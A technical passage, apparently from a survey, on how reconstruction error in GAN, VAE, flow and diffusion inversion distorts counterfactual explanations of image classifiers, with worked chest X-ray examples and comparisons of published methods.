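All the comparisons so far leave the edited image without the detail that inversion lost. A researcher can also try to put that detail back. The residual, r = x − x̂, already records it pixel by pixel, and the simplest residual correction adds it to the edited image:

$$x'_{\text{corr}} = x' + r = x + (x' - \hat{x})$$

The right-hand side is the original plus the change the edit made to the reconstruction. Without an edit, x′ equals x̂, so the correction returns the original exactly and the classifier score does not change.

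The correction also makes it possible to estimate how an edit affects the original image, which a comparison with the reconstruction cannot do. In the earlier example, the X-ray had an opacity in each lung, but the reconstruction lost the left one, so removing the right one lowered the score from 0.9 to 0.1. Adding the residual restores the left opacity, and the score stays at 0.9, as it would after the same edit to the original X-ray.

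With no edit, the correction returns the original image even if the generator produces the same grey square for every code, so recovering the original is not evidence of a good inversion. The no-edit test therefore has to use the uncorrected reconstructions.

### Ghosts and retained evidence

The residual stays at fixed positions, but an edit can move or reshape objects. Suppose a row of five pixels contains a bright line, the reconstruction draws it at 60% of its strength, and an edit moves it two pixels to the right:

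| Image | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Original | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Reconstruction | 0, 0.6, 0, 0, 0 |
| Residual | 0, 0.4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Edited image | 0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0 |
| Corrected image | 0, 0.4, 0, 0.6, 0 |

The corrected image has a faint copy of the line at its old position, and the line at the new position is still too weak. If the generator cannot reproduce an earring and an edit turns the head, adding the residual puts the earring back where it was before the turn. The classifier may respond to this misplaced detail, and the measured effect of the edit then includes that response.

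Moving the residual along with the face does not solve the problem. In *High-Fidelity GAN Inversion for Image Attribute Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used facial landmarks to estimate how the face moved during editing, warped the residual to match, and added it to the pixels of the edited image. The results still had obvious artifacts.

Ghosts are at least visible, but a more serious failure occurs when the residual contains the evidence under study. Suppose a classifier gives an X-ray a score of 0.9 because of a lesion, and inversion drops the lesion. An edit meant to remove the lesion then changes nothing, so x′ = x̂. Adding the residual back restores the lesion, so the corrected image is identical to the original and also scores 0.9. The classifier therefore wrongly appears not to use the lesion.

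If the reconstruction keeps part of the lesion, the correction understates its effect. Suppose a share q of the lesion's contrast survives inversion, and the edit removes all of that. The residual then puts back the remaining 1 − q. If the lesion contributes L to the logit in proportion to its contrast, the measured change is

$$f(x'_{\text{corr}}) - f(x) = -qL$$

when the true effect of removing the lesion is −L. With L = 3 and q = 0.4, the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.73. Removing the whole lesion would have lowered it to 0.31.

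In both X-ray examples, the residual restores a sign of disease. It should restore the left opacity, which the edit was not meant to change, but not the lesion, which the edit was meant to remove. The residual alone does not distinguish the two cases. Edits that add a lesion to a healthy image are safer, because the residual has no lesion to restore.

Scoring the uncorrected reconstruction can show whether the residual contains something that matters to the classifier. For example, if the original X-ray scores 0.9 and the reconstruction without its lesion scores 0.3, the reconstruction shift is −0.6, so the residual must contain something that matters. A person or a separate detector can then check whether the lesion is absent from the corrected image.

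### Noise abduction in VAEs

Some causal models make nearly the same correction in a different way. A structural causal model describes an image as a function of named causes, such as a patient's age and disease, and of noise that stands for everything else. In 2020, Pawlowski and colleagues proposed deep structural causal models, which use neural networks for these functions. Ribeiro and colleagues built on them with hierarchical VAEs in 2023. *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* describes such a model for medical teaching. The model takes an X-ray labelled healthy, pneumonia or pleural effusion and generates versions of it for the other two labels.

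Suppose the decoder predicts a mean μ and a scale σ for every pixel from the latent code z and the attributes a:

$$x = \mu(z,a) + \sigma(z,a) \odot \varepsilon$$

where ε is standard Gaussian noise. A counterfactual takes three steps:

1. Abduction: infer z with the encoder and solve for the noise, ε = (x − μ)/σ.
2. Intervention: replace the attributes a with a′, for example "diseased" with "healthy".
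3. Prediction: decode with the same z and ε, but the new attributes.

With primes for the values under a′, this gives the formula mentioned earlier for the VAEs in the counterfactual benchmark:

$$x' = \mu' + \sigma' \odot \varepsilon = \mu' + \frac{\sigma'}{\sigma} \odot (x - \mu)$$

The mean μ is the VAE's reconstruction, so x − μ is the residual. If the intervention leaves the scale unchanged, σ′ = σ and

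$$x' = \mu' + r = x + (\mu' - \mu)$$

which is the pixel correction. A decoder with a fixed scale always gives this result, with the same ghosts and the same risk of retained evidence.

If the scale does change, the counterfactual contains a weaker or stronger copy of the residual. Suppose a lesion is 0.3 brighter than the predicted mean and the scale σ is 0.05, so ε = 6. If the healthy version has a scale of 0.02, the lesion reappears 0.12 brighter than the new mean. It would disappear only if the scale fell to zero, and a scale above 0.05 would make it stand out more than before.

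A standard Gaussian variable exceeds 6 only about once in a billion draws, so the noise value of 6 suggests that the image contains something the decoder did not predict. A map of the largest noise values can show where such content is.

The method assumes that the noise is independent of the attributes, so a lesion caused by the disease should be in the mean, not in the noise. Training a small classifier to predict the disease from the noise ε alone can test this, as in the earlier test for leakage into the latent code. If the classifier succeeds, reusing the noise may put evidence of the disease back into a "healthy" counterfactual. The same test works for an ordinary residual.

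### Masked blending

Masked blending restores the original only outside a chosen region. With a mask M that is 1 where the edit may act and 0 elsewhere, the blended image is

$$x'_M = M \odot x' + (1-M) \odot x$$

This keeps the background exactly as it was and leaves no ghosts inside the region, where the decoded image replaces the original completely. But it assumes that everything the edit should change lies inside the mask. If a smile edit also raises the cheeks and the mask covers only the mouth, blending discards the change in the cheeks. The discarded share of the edit is easy to compute:

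$$\frac{\|(1-M) \odot (x'-\hat{x})\|^2}{\|x'-\hat{x}\|^2}$$

Reconstruction error also remains inside the mask. Suppose a mask around a catheter on an X-ray happens to cover a small lesion, which inversion loses. The original scores 0.90, and the blended image without the catheter scores 0.30. Before crediting the catheter with the difference, the researcher should blend the unedited reconstruction into the original with the same mask:

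$$\hat{x}_M = M \odot \hat{x} + (1-M) \odot x$$

If this image scores 0.35, the edit effect is only −0.05. The other −0.55 comes from reconstruction inside the mask.

Whether evidence lost in inversion can reappear in the blended image depends on how the mask is made. If inversion dropped the lesion and the edit had nothing to remove, a mask of the pixels that the edit changed, where x′ differs from x̂, will be empty. The blended image is then the original, lesion included, just as with the pixel correction. A mask that a radiologist draws around the lesion on the original avoids this problem.

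### Region constraints in recent methods

In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2025) made the mask part of the definition of a counterfactual. The new image must have the target class, and every pixel outside a region R must equal the original. In their example of why this is needed, an earlier method altered a photograph of a jay until the classifier labelled it a bulbul. The method changed the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption, so nobody could tell which of these changes affected the label.

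Their method, RCSB, fills in the region with a generative model related to diffusion models, guided by the classifier. Users can draw the region or let RCSB choose it:

1. Compute how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's prediction.
2. Divide the image into square cells and add up the absolute contributions in each cell.
3. Keep the highest-scoring cells until they cover a set share of the image.

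The cells matter because selecting single pixels gave a scattered region. With cells of 16 × 16 pixels and 5% of the area selected, the region in one photograph of a squirrel was the squirrel's head.

A smaller region keeps more of the photograph but can make the class harder to change. For zebras and sorrel horses, a region of 10% changed the class of 94.7% of images, compared with 99.7% for a region of 30%, though the strength of the classifier's guidance also differed between these settings. For cheetahs and cougars, and for Egyptian and Persian cats, nearly every image changed class with either size.

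Sobieski and colleagues correctly argue that a user can state "with certainty" that the new prediction comes from the modified region, since nothing else in the image differs. But the model may have redrawn other details in that region, so the intended feature did not necessarily cause the change. Filling the region once without guidance from the classifier, and scoring the result, would give a baseline much like the blended reconstruction.

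*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) directly addresses a VAE's reconstruction error. It edits an image in the VAE's latent space and repeatedly updates a mask from a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most support the target class. The mask starts from the top 5% of pixels for smiles, 12% for age and 30% for changes of object class. CLEAR then keeps the largest connected area and widens it slightly. It copies the original pixels into the result everywhere outside the final mask.

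CLEAR also blends the original with the decoded image during the search, before each run of the classifier, so VAE errors outside the mask cannot influence the direction of the edit. Zeng and colleagues tested both uses of the original image on smiles. The table includes the average number of other facial attributes that changed.

| Version | FID | Other attributes changed | Images that changed class |
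|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 2.18 | 1.30 | 99.6% |
| No original pixels in the final image | 3.52 | 1.61 | 99.6% |
| No blending before the classifier runs | 9.74 | 3.07 | 99.6% |

Copying the original pixels into the final image made it more faithful without affecting how often the class changed. Blending during the search made a much larger difference, but the version without blending also computed the saliency map from the decoded image, so the edits may have fallen in different places. The share of images that changed class was also so close to 100% that we can learn little from it about reconstruction shift.

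FID also favours methods like these, because an image that is mostly copied from a real photograph tends to resemble real photographs. Zeng and colleagues similarly note that their own background error, which is zero by construction, confirms that the copying works, but not that the mask is in the right place or that its boundary is seamless.

According to Zeng and colleagues, the 2025 method ECED also uses a mask but repairs the background by optimizing its latent representation and fine-tuning the VAE's decoder for every image. This takes longer than copying pixels.

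### Returning detail through the generator's features

A generator can also receive the lost detail in its intermediate features, so that its remaining layers can blend it into the edited image. Wang and colleagues' method, HFGI, works as follows:

1. Invert the photograph with e4e, whose codes edit well, and compute the residual.
2. Edit the code and decode it to get a first edited image.
3. Pass this image and the residual through an alignment network, which moves the lost detail to where it belongs after the edit.
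4. Convert the aligned residual into feature maps and add them to the generator's early layers.
5. Decode the edited code again with these additions.

At layer i, the addition has the form

$$F_{i+1} = g_i \odot \mathrm{Layer}_i(F_i, w_i) + h_i$$

where F stands for the feature maps, h contains the lost detail, and the gate g can suppress features that the code got wrong. If the gates were all 1 and the only addition were the unaligned residual after the last layer, this would be the pixel correction.

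On 1,500 faces, HFGI reduced the LPIPS distance of e4e's reconstructions from 0.221 to 0.127. It took 0.24 seconds per image, while generator tuning took 283 seconds and reached an LPIPS distance of 0.132. Wang and colleagues also asked 30 people to choose the edited image that was more faithful to the photograph and properly edited. The participants preferred HFGI to e4e in 84.4% of comparisons and to pSp in 81.2%. These choices suggest that HFGI improved fidelity without the usual loss of editability.

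Training the alignment network does not solve the problem of retained evidence. Wang and colleagues distorted the residual with random changes of perspective and trained the network to recover the undistorted version. This taught the network to move detail, but the correct output always contained the whole residual, and no example showed an edit that should delete part of it, such as a lesion. The network could in principle leave out such detail, but the alignment loss does not reward that. Wang and colleagues also report that the alignment can fail when the viewpoint changes greatly.

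Other methods transform the features themselves. *StyleRes* (2022) trains a network to adapt the residual features to each edit and finds that a cycle-consistency loss helps preserve detail. *Gradual Residuals Alignment* (2024) argues that methods that inject as much lost detail as possible at once produce inconsistent content and artifacts after edits such as a change of pose.

Training StyleFeatureEditor, from *The Devil is in the Details* (2024), requires examples of correctly edited features, which do not exist for real photographs. The method creates training pairs by inverting each photograph into W+, editing the code, and decoding it before and after the edit. The paper reports significantly better edits, even with high-resolution features. But both images in a pair lack the detail that W+ could not hold, so the network cannot learn from them what should happen to a lesion lost in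 inversion when an edit removes the disease.

He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, adapted StyleFeatureEditor to medical counterfactuals. They trained a network to split each W+ code into a part common to two classes, such as healthy and tumour, and a part specific to one of them. Swapping the specific parts between two images makes the counterfactuals, and a second stage refines the result in StyleGAN2's feature space. A classifier trained on real images then scored the swapped images. The table gives the share that it assigned to the intended class, along with the LPIPS distance of unedited reconstructions. (Each LPIPS value is for the first class named.)

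| Images | LPIPS without → with refinement | Intended class without → with refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI, healthy and tumour | 0.054 → 0.004 | 93.9% → 91.4% |
| Two types of white blood cell | 0.139 → 0.004 | 97.9% → 98.1% |
| Retinal scans, macular edema and drusen | 0.108 → 0.014 | 87.6% → 86.3% |

Refinement made the reconstructions far more accurate. On the brain scans, it cut the squared pixel error by a factor of about 26, but the success rate of the swaps fell by 2.5 percentage points. If each of the 2,000 test images counted once, that is about 50 images, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences in success rate for the cells and retinas are small enough to be due to chance.

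More accurate features may bring back traces of the original class, which could explain the fall. He and Gori did not test for this, and the refinement may have weakened the edits in some other way. They write that refinement improves detail without changing the edit's semantic effect, but this fits their example images better than it fits the brain-scan scores.

### Preserving anatomy and foreign objects in chest X-rays

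A training loss can also make the generator itself preserve small details, with no need to add them back afterwards. Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, trained an encoder and a GAN to redraw a chest X-ray with any desired classifier score. Encoders tend to lose pacemakers and other foreign objects, and a reader may then think that the counterfactual shows a different patient. Their reconstruction loss has two parts:

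$$\sum_j \frac{\sum S_j(x) \odot |x-\hat{x}|}{\sum S_j(x)} + \mathrm{KL}\big(O(x)\,\|\,O(\hat{x})\big)$$

S is a segmentation network, and S_j marks the pixels in region j, such as the heart. The first part averages the pixel error within each region and sums the averages, so a small region counts as much as a large one. If the heart covers 10% of the image, an error there has ten times the weight it would have in an average over all pixels.

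O is a network that detects foreign objects. In the journal version, Singla (2023), O draws boxes around likely objects in the original image and then estimates the probability that each box still contains an object in the reconstruction. The second part of the loss penalizes differences between the probabilities for the original and those for the reconstruction.

Singla and colleagues apply the loss to unedited reconstructions and to images that they edit and then return to the original score. They do not apply it to the counterfactual itself, to avoid biasing the explanation towards foreign objects or details of particular regions. If a classifier uses pacemakers as a shortcut for detecting heart disease, copying the pacemaker back from the original would prevent the counterfactual from revealing that shortcut, whereas this generator can still remove it. Because the loss applies once the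 image is returned to its original score, training still encourages the generator to keep some record of the pacemaker in the counterfactual, possibly as a hidden signal like CycleGAN's.

With the new loss, a detector still found 52% of pacemakers in the counterfactuals, up from 40% with an ordinary pixel loss. For other hardware, the share rose from 32% to 63%. The detector was 80% accurate, so it may have missed some objects. Even so, many counterfactuals probably lost the patient's pacemaker.

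The complete method changed the classifier's decision in 91% of images for an enlarged heart, 97% for pleural effusion and 98% for edema. Those figures compare the counterfactual with the original, so they include any reconstruction shift. A plot of the requested score against the classifier's average score comes closer to a no-edit test. It groups X-rays by their original score, and where the requested score matches the original, the image is an unedited reconstruction. The lines run roughly along the diagonal, so the average shifts appear modest. But individual decisions can change even when the average shift is small. The generator also receives the requested score as an input, so a matching score is weak evidence here, as it is for StylEx.

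The journal version also includes ratings by 12 radiology residents. On a five-point scale, they gave the images 4.14 for looking like the same patient, compared with 4.51 for images from a CycleGAN. But the CycleGAN changed the classifier's decision about the heart in only 43% of images, and some residents remarked that its images were almost identical to the original. A high rating for looking like the same patient can therefore mean that the model changed little in the image.

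### Effects on the classifier and on appearance

Most of the evidence for these corrections concerns appearance:

| Correction | Evidence on appearance | Evidence on a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Warped residual added in pixels | Obvious artifacts | None from Wang and colleagues |
| HFGI | Lower LPIPS; people preferred its edits | None from Wang and colleagues |
| Feature refinement by He and Gori | Much lower LPIPS | Edits succeeded less often on brain scans, about as often on cells and retinas |
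| Region and object losses by Singla and colleagues | Detectors found more foreign objects | High rates of changed decisions and average scores close to those requested, for the complete method |
| Region constraint in RCSB | Lower FID with smaller regions | For zebras and sorrels, fewer images changed class with smaller regions |
| Original pixels copied by CLEAR | Lower FID | No effect on how often the class changed |

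The classifier results mostly measure how often the edited image reaches the target class. A correction could leave that rate unchanged and still alter how much of the change in score comes from the edit. To test this, a researcher would need to score both the unedited reconstruction and the edited image, with and without the correction. HFGI and feature refinement do not reproduce the original exactly, so scoring their corrected reconstructions would also show how much reconstruction shift remains.

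## Whether flows and diffusion models avoid the problem

Instead of restoring lost detail, a researcher can choose a generative model that loses less of it. Normalizing flows reproduce any photograph exactly, and some diffusion models come close. Exact inversion removes the reconstruction shift, but it does not make the later edit realistic or confine it to one concept. Many recent methods also still put an autoencoder in front of the flow or diffusion model, so they can still lose detail.

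### Why a normalizing flow inverts exactly

A normalizing flow is a network in which every layer can run backwards. Its code has as many numbers as the image has pixel values, so it compresses nothing. A common type of layer splits its input into two halves, u and v. It leaves u alone and uses it to rescale and shift v:

$$u' = u, \qquad v' = v \odot e^{s(u)} + t(u)$$

Here s and t are ordinary neural networks. Nobody has to invert them, because u comes out unchanged and the backward pass can compute s and t from it again:

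$$v = \big(v' - t(u')\big) \odot e^{-s(u')}$$

A normalizing flow is invertible, so it can serve as the encoder E, with its inverse as the generator G. Apart from rounding error, G(E(x)) = x and the reconstruction shift is zero for every classifier.

*ECINN* uses a flow that is itself the classifier. Each class y has a centre μ_y in the latent space, and the predicted class is the one with the nearest centre. To move an image from class p to class q, the method adds a multiple of Δ, the difference between the average codes of the training images in the two predicted classes:

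$$x' = G\big(E(x) + \alpha\Delta\big)$$

With two classes, the logit for q is a straight line in α:

$$\ell(\alpha) = \ell(0) + \alpha\,(\mu_q - \mu_p)\cdot\Delta$$

At α = 0 the output is the original photograph, so the edit accounts for the whole change in score. The formula directly gives the value of α that reaches the decision boundary, and computing a counterfactual takes about as long as running the classifier twice.

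One experiment in *ECINN* uses the kind of evidence that a VAE can omit with little increase in reconstruction error. *ECINN* gave handwritten digits random labels and marked each label by turning one of ten pixels in the top left corner white. The counterfactuals moved the white pixel and left the digit unchanged.

The method worked less well on faces. In low-resolution photographs, some of the opened or closed mouths looked unrealistic, and a few images had artifacts at the edge. *ECINN* suggests that a flow with 200 million parameters instead of 40 million would fix this, but does not test one. The invertible classifiers were also less accurate than a standard network, Inception-V3, on three of four facial attributes. For heavy makeup, the invertible classifier had an error rate of 12.7%, compared with 10.8% for Inception-V3, although Inception-V3 received larger images. *ECINN* compares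 its results with heat-map methods, so it offers no evidence on whether a flow makes better counterfactuals than a GAN.

A more serious limit is that *ECINN* can explain only classifiers that are themselves invertible. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2022) instead searches in a generative model's coordinates, using gradient ascent on the score for the target class. In one version of the method, the map between codes and images is exactly diffeomorphic, meaning smooth and smoothly invertible, which rules out a reconstruction shift. The other version's map is only approximately diffeomorphic, so a shift remains possible.

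### What a flow's edit can still get wrong

An earlier workshop paper, *Diffeomorphic Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (Dombrowski, Gerken and Kessel, 2021), connects gradient ascent on a flow's codes with ascent along the data manifold, the set of realistic images. A small step changes the image by about λJJᵀ∇f(x), as in Gifsplanation, but a flow's derivative matrix J is square and invertible. A flow can therefore shrink pixel patterns that vary little in its training data, but it can't block any pattern completely, as a narrow bottleneck does with most of them.

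The earlier two-feature example, with logit 0.1x₁ + 5x₂ − 0.3, shows how this affects an explanation. The linear autoencoder dropped x₂, but a linear flow with x₁ = 3z₁ and x₂ = 0.2z₂ reproduces the image (2, 0.3) exactly, so the logit stays at 1.4. Gradient descent on the flow's codes brings the logit to zero by lowering x₁ by 1.16 and x₂ by 0.26. The fall in x₂ causes 92% of the change in logit, but a person comparing the two images would mostly notice the change in x₁.

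### Flows inside an autoencoder

Flows that work on pixels may also learn local correlations more than content, according to *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows* (Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues, 2026). Its method, PLACE, therefore puts the flow in the latent space of an autoencoder. The flow only estimates how probable a code is for the target class, and the search favours probable codes. The autoencoder still encodes the photograph and decodes the result into an image, so its reconstruction error remains.

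PLACE's loss penalizes the LPIPS distance between the counterfactual and the original photograph. Like Liu and colleagues' penalty, it therefore mixes repairing reconstruction error with editing the image.

The density term also doesn't guarantee realism. On celebrity faces, the older method REVISE, which searches the latent space without a flow, reached a higher log density than PLACE (−1909 against −1951), but its images were far worse, with an FID of 443 against 124. Codes to which the flow assigns high probability can evidently decode into poor images.

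*LeapFactual* edits a code that comes from a VAE's encoder or from GAN inversion. Its flow moves the code part of the way towards random noise under the current class, then back under the target class, and repeats this until the classifier's output changes. The algorithm gets the current class by classifying the decoded code, and never classifies the original. If reconstruction alone has already produced the target class, the two movements cancel, and the method returns the unedited reconstruction as its counterfactual. Latent-CF doesn't classify the original either.

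The experiments in *LeapFactual* do not measure reconstruction error. On handwritten digits, the paper compares the shape of each counterfactual with the VAE's reconstruction of the input, which is a fair way to judge the edit but leaves out the VAE's error. On faces, 99.3% of 1,024 images reached the target class in the longest run, but StyleGAN3 had generated all of the starting images, so the method did not have to invert any photographs.

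*CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) removes the decoder, so no detail can be lost in decoding. Its flow starts from the image's pixels and moves them towards the target class. The method uses a VAE only during training, to pair each image with a similar one from the target class. But the paired images also differ in ways unrelated to class, and the flow may learn some of those differences. The training loss also includes the classifier, so the hidden-signal objection applies. The published examples are handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

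### Diffusion inversion and its error

DDIM runs a diffusion model's denoising steps deterministically, so the same noise always gives the same picture. One step is

$$x_{t-1} = a_t\, x_t + b_t\, \epsilon(x_t, t)$$

where ε(x_t, t) is the noise that the network detects in the noisy image x_t, and a_t and b_t are fixed numbers. To invert a photograph, one has to run the steps backwards and solve for x_t. That requires the network's output at x_t, which is the image still to be found. DDIM inversion uses the output at x_{t−1} in its place, which causes an error in every step of

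$$\frac{b_t}{a_t}\Big[\epsilon(x_t, t) - \epsilon(x_{t-1}, t)\Big]$$

Both b_t and the difference in brackets shrink as the steps get smaller. If the network is smooth, doubling the number of steps therefore cuts the error of each step to about a quarter and the total error to about half.

For example, suppose each of N denoising steps multiplies a pixel's value by 1 + 1/N. An exact inversion would divide by the same number at each step, but the approximate inversion multiplies by 1 − 1/N. After the round trip, the pixel has (1 − 1/N²)^N of its original value, which is 90% with 10 steps and 98% with 50.

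Text-to-image models usually add guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the prompt T by a weight w:

$$\epsilon_w = \epsilon(x_t, t) + w\big[\epsilon(x_t, t, T) - \epsilon(x_t, t)\big]$$

A large w also magnifies the inversion error. If guidance tripled the change per step in the example, the pixel would keep only 83.5% of its value after 50 steps. Some pipelines invert without guidance and then generate with it, so the two directions follow different equations and adding steps will not make them agree. The no-edit test should therefore keep the original prompt but use the same guidance weight as the edit.

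*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* uses exact inversion, which avoids the approximation. However, its stored noise probably has the same weakness as noise abduction in VAEs, in that it could bring back a lesion the edit was meant to remove.

### Diffusion autoencoders

Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, use a diffusion autoencoder, which gives each image two codes. A semantic code, typically of 512 numbers, holds most of the content. A noise code as large as the image, found by DDIM inversion, holds small details such as earrings and single strands of hair. The generator needs both to reproduce the photograph accurately. An edit changes only the semantic code:

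1. Make many small random changes to one image's semantic code and decode each result.
2. Record the classifier's score and the LPIPS distance from the original image.
3. Train a small network to predict these two numbers from the code.
4. Use that network's gradient as the direction of the edit, for this image and for all others.
5. For each image, try several distances along the direction and keep the best result.

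The method uses only the classifier's outputs, so it can explain a classifier behind an online service, which StylEx and OCTET cannot. On chest X-rays, a single direction changed the pleural effusion decision for 91% of images, but the lung lesion decision for only 75%.

Sobieski and Biecek also compare published results for the age classifier on celebrity faces. DiVE uses a VAE, STEEX a GAN, and ACE a diffusion model with gradients from the classifier. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that a face recognition network matched to the same person, and the average number of facial attributes that changed.

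| Method | Generative model | Same person | Attributes changed | Images that changed class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiVE | VAE | 32.3% | 6.76 | – |
| STEEX | GAN | 96.0% | 5.63 | – |
| Global Counterfactual Directions | Diffusion autoencoder | 99.0% | 4.51 | 96.0% |
| ACE | Diffusion model | 99.6% | 1.53 | 95.0% |

The two diffusion methods kept identity best, although the GAN was close behind. The methods differ in more than the generator, so the table cannot show how much of this advantage comes from better inversion. ACE and the diffusion autoencoder kept identity and changed decisions almost equally well, yet one changed three times as many attributes as the other. Most of that difference must come from how they edit. In one of Sobieski and Biecek's own examples, an edit to a smile also altered the eyes, the nose and a hair clip.

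### The autoencoder in latent diffusion

Stable Diffusion and similar models run the diffusion process on the codes of a VAE, to save computation. Every photograph passes through that VAE, even if the diffusion inversion is perfect. Write x_A for the photograph after the autoencoder alone, and x̂ for the result of the full inversion. The reconstruction shift then has two parts:

$$f(\hat{x}) - f(x) = \underbrace{f(x_A) - f(x)}_{\text{autoencoder}} + \underbrace{f(\hat{x}) - f(x_A)}_{\text{diffusion inversion}}$$

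Exact diffusion inversion makes only the second part zero. The first part can be very large, as it was for the detector of generated images that Nebioglu and colleagues tested. That detector is close to a worst case, though, because it was trained to find a decoder's traces.

*PRISM* provides the most relevant evidence for an ordinary classifier. It fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on chest X-rays but leaves the VAE unchanged. The VAE encodes a 512 × 512 image as 16,384 numbers, one for every 16 pixels of a greyscale X-ray. *PRISM* passes original and inverted X-rays through a classifier and describes the changes in the logits as close to zero.

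This is encouraging, but *PRISM* shows only a few example pairs and does not give the number of images, the size of the shifts or a breakdown by class. If the claim rested on ten images and none had changed class, the 95% interval for decision preservation would still start at 72%. The classifier in the main experiments has four outputs, for pleural effusion, an enlarged heart, support devices and no finding. The first three tend to be large and visible, so the result does not show whether decisions that depend on small details are preserved. *PRISM* reports that the small lettering in the corner of an X-ray came back illegible, with or without an edit. The output of a classifier that had learned to recognize a hospital from that lettering could shift considerably.

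*PRISM* also compares its method with GANterfactual, a GAN-based method, on removing medical devices. The average pixel difference between original and counterfactual was 0.031 for *PRISM* and 0.091 for the GAN. The GAN often failed to remove the device at all, so its larger difference suggests that it changed more of what it should have kept. The comparison is rough, because the GAN worked at 224 × 224 pixels.

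Even with good inversion, *PRISM*'s edits sometimes changed more than the intended concept. Prompting for a normal heart also removed the patient's pacemaker, although removing a pleural effusion from the same patient left the pacemaker in place. In another X-ray, removing the devices made the patient look more female. If the classifier's score changes after such an edit, comparing it with the reconstruction baseline cannot show whether the heart or the pacemaker was responsible.

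### When replacing the GAN or VAE is worth it

If a GAN already passes the no-edit test, with small shifts in every class, exact inversion adds little. The remaining problems are in the edit, and a new generator may make the edits better or worse.

If the GAN fails because it loses content, the evidence for pixel-space flows is strongest for small images when the classifier may depend on a few pixels. Diffusion is more practical for large photographs or scans. Before fine-tuning a latent diffusion model, it is worth running the test images through its autoencoder alone and scoring the reconstructions with the classifier, which takes one pass per image and no training. If too many decisions change, better diffusion inversion will not recover the lost content, so the options are to retrain the autoencoder or use a diffusion model that works directly on pixels.
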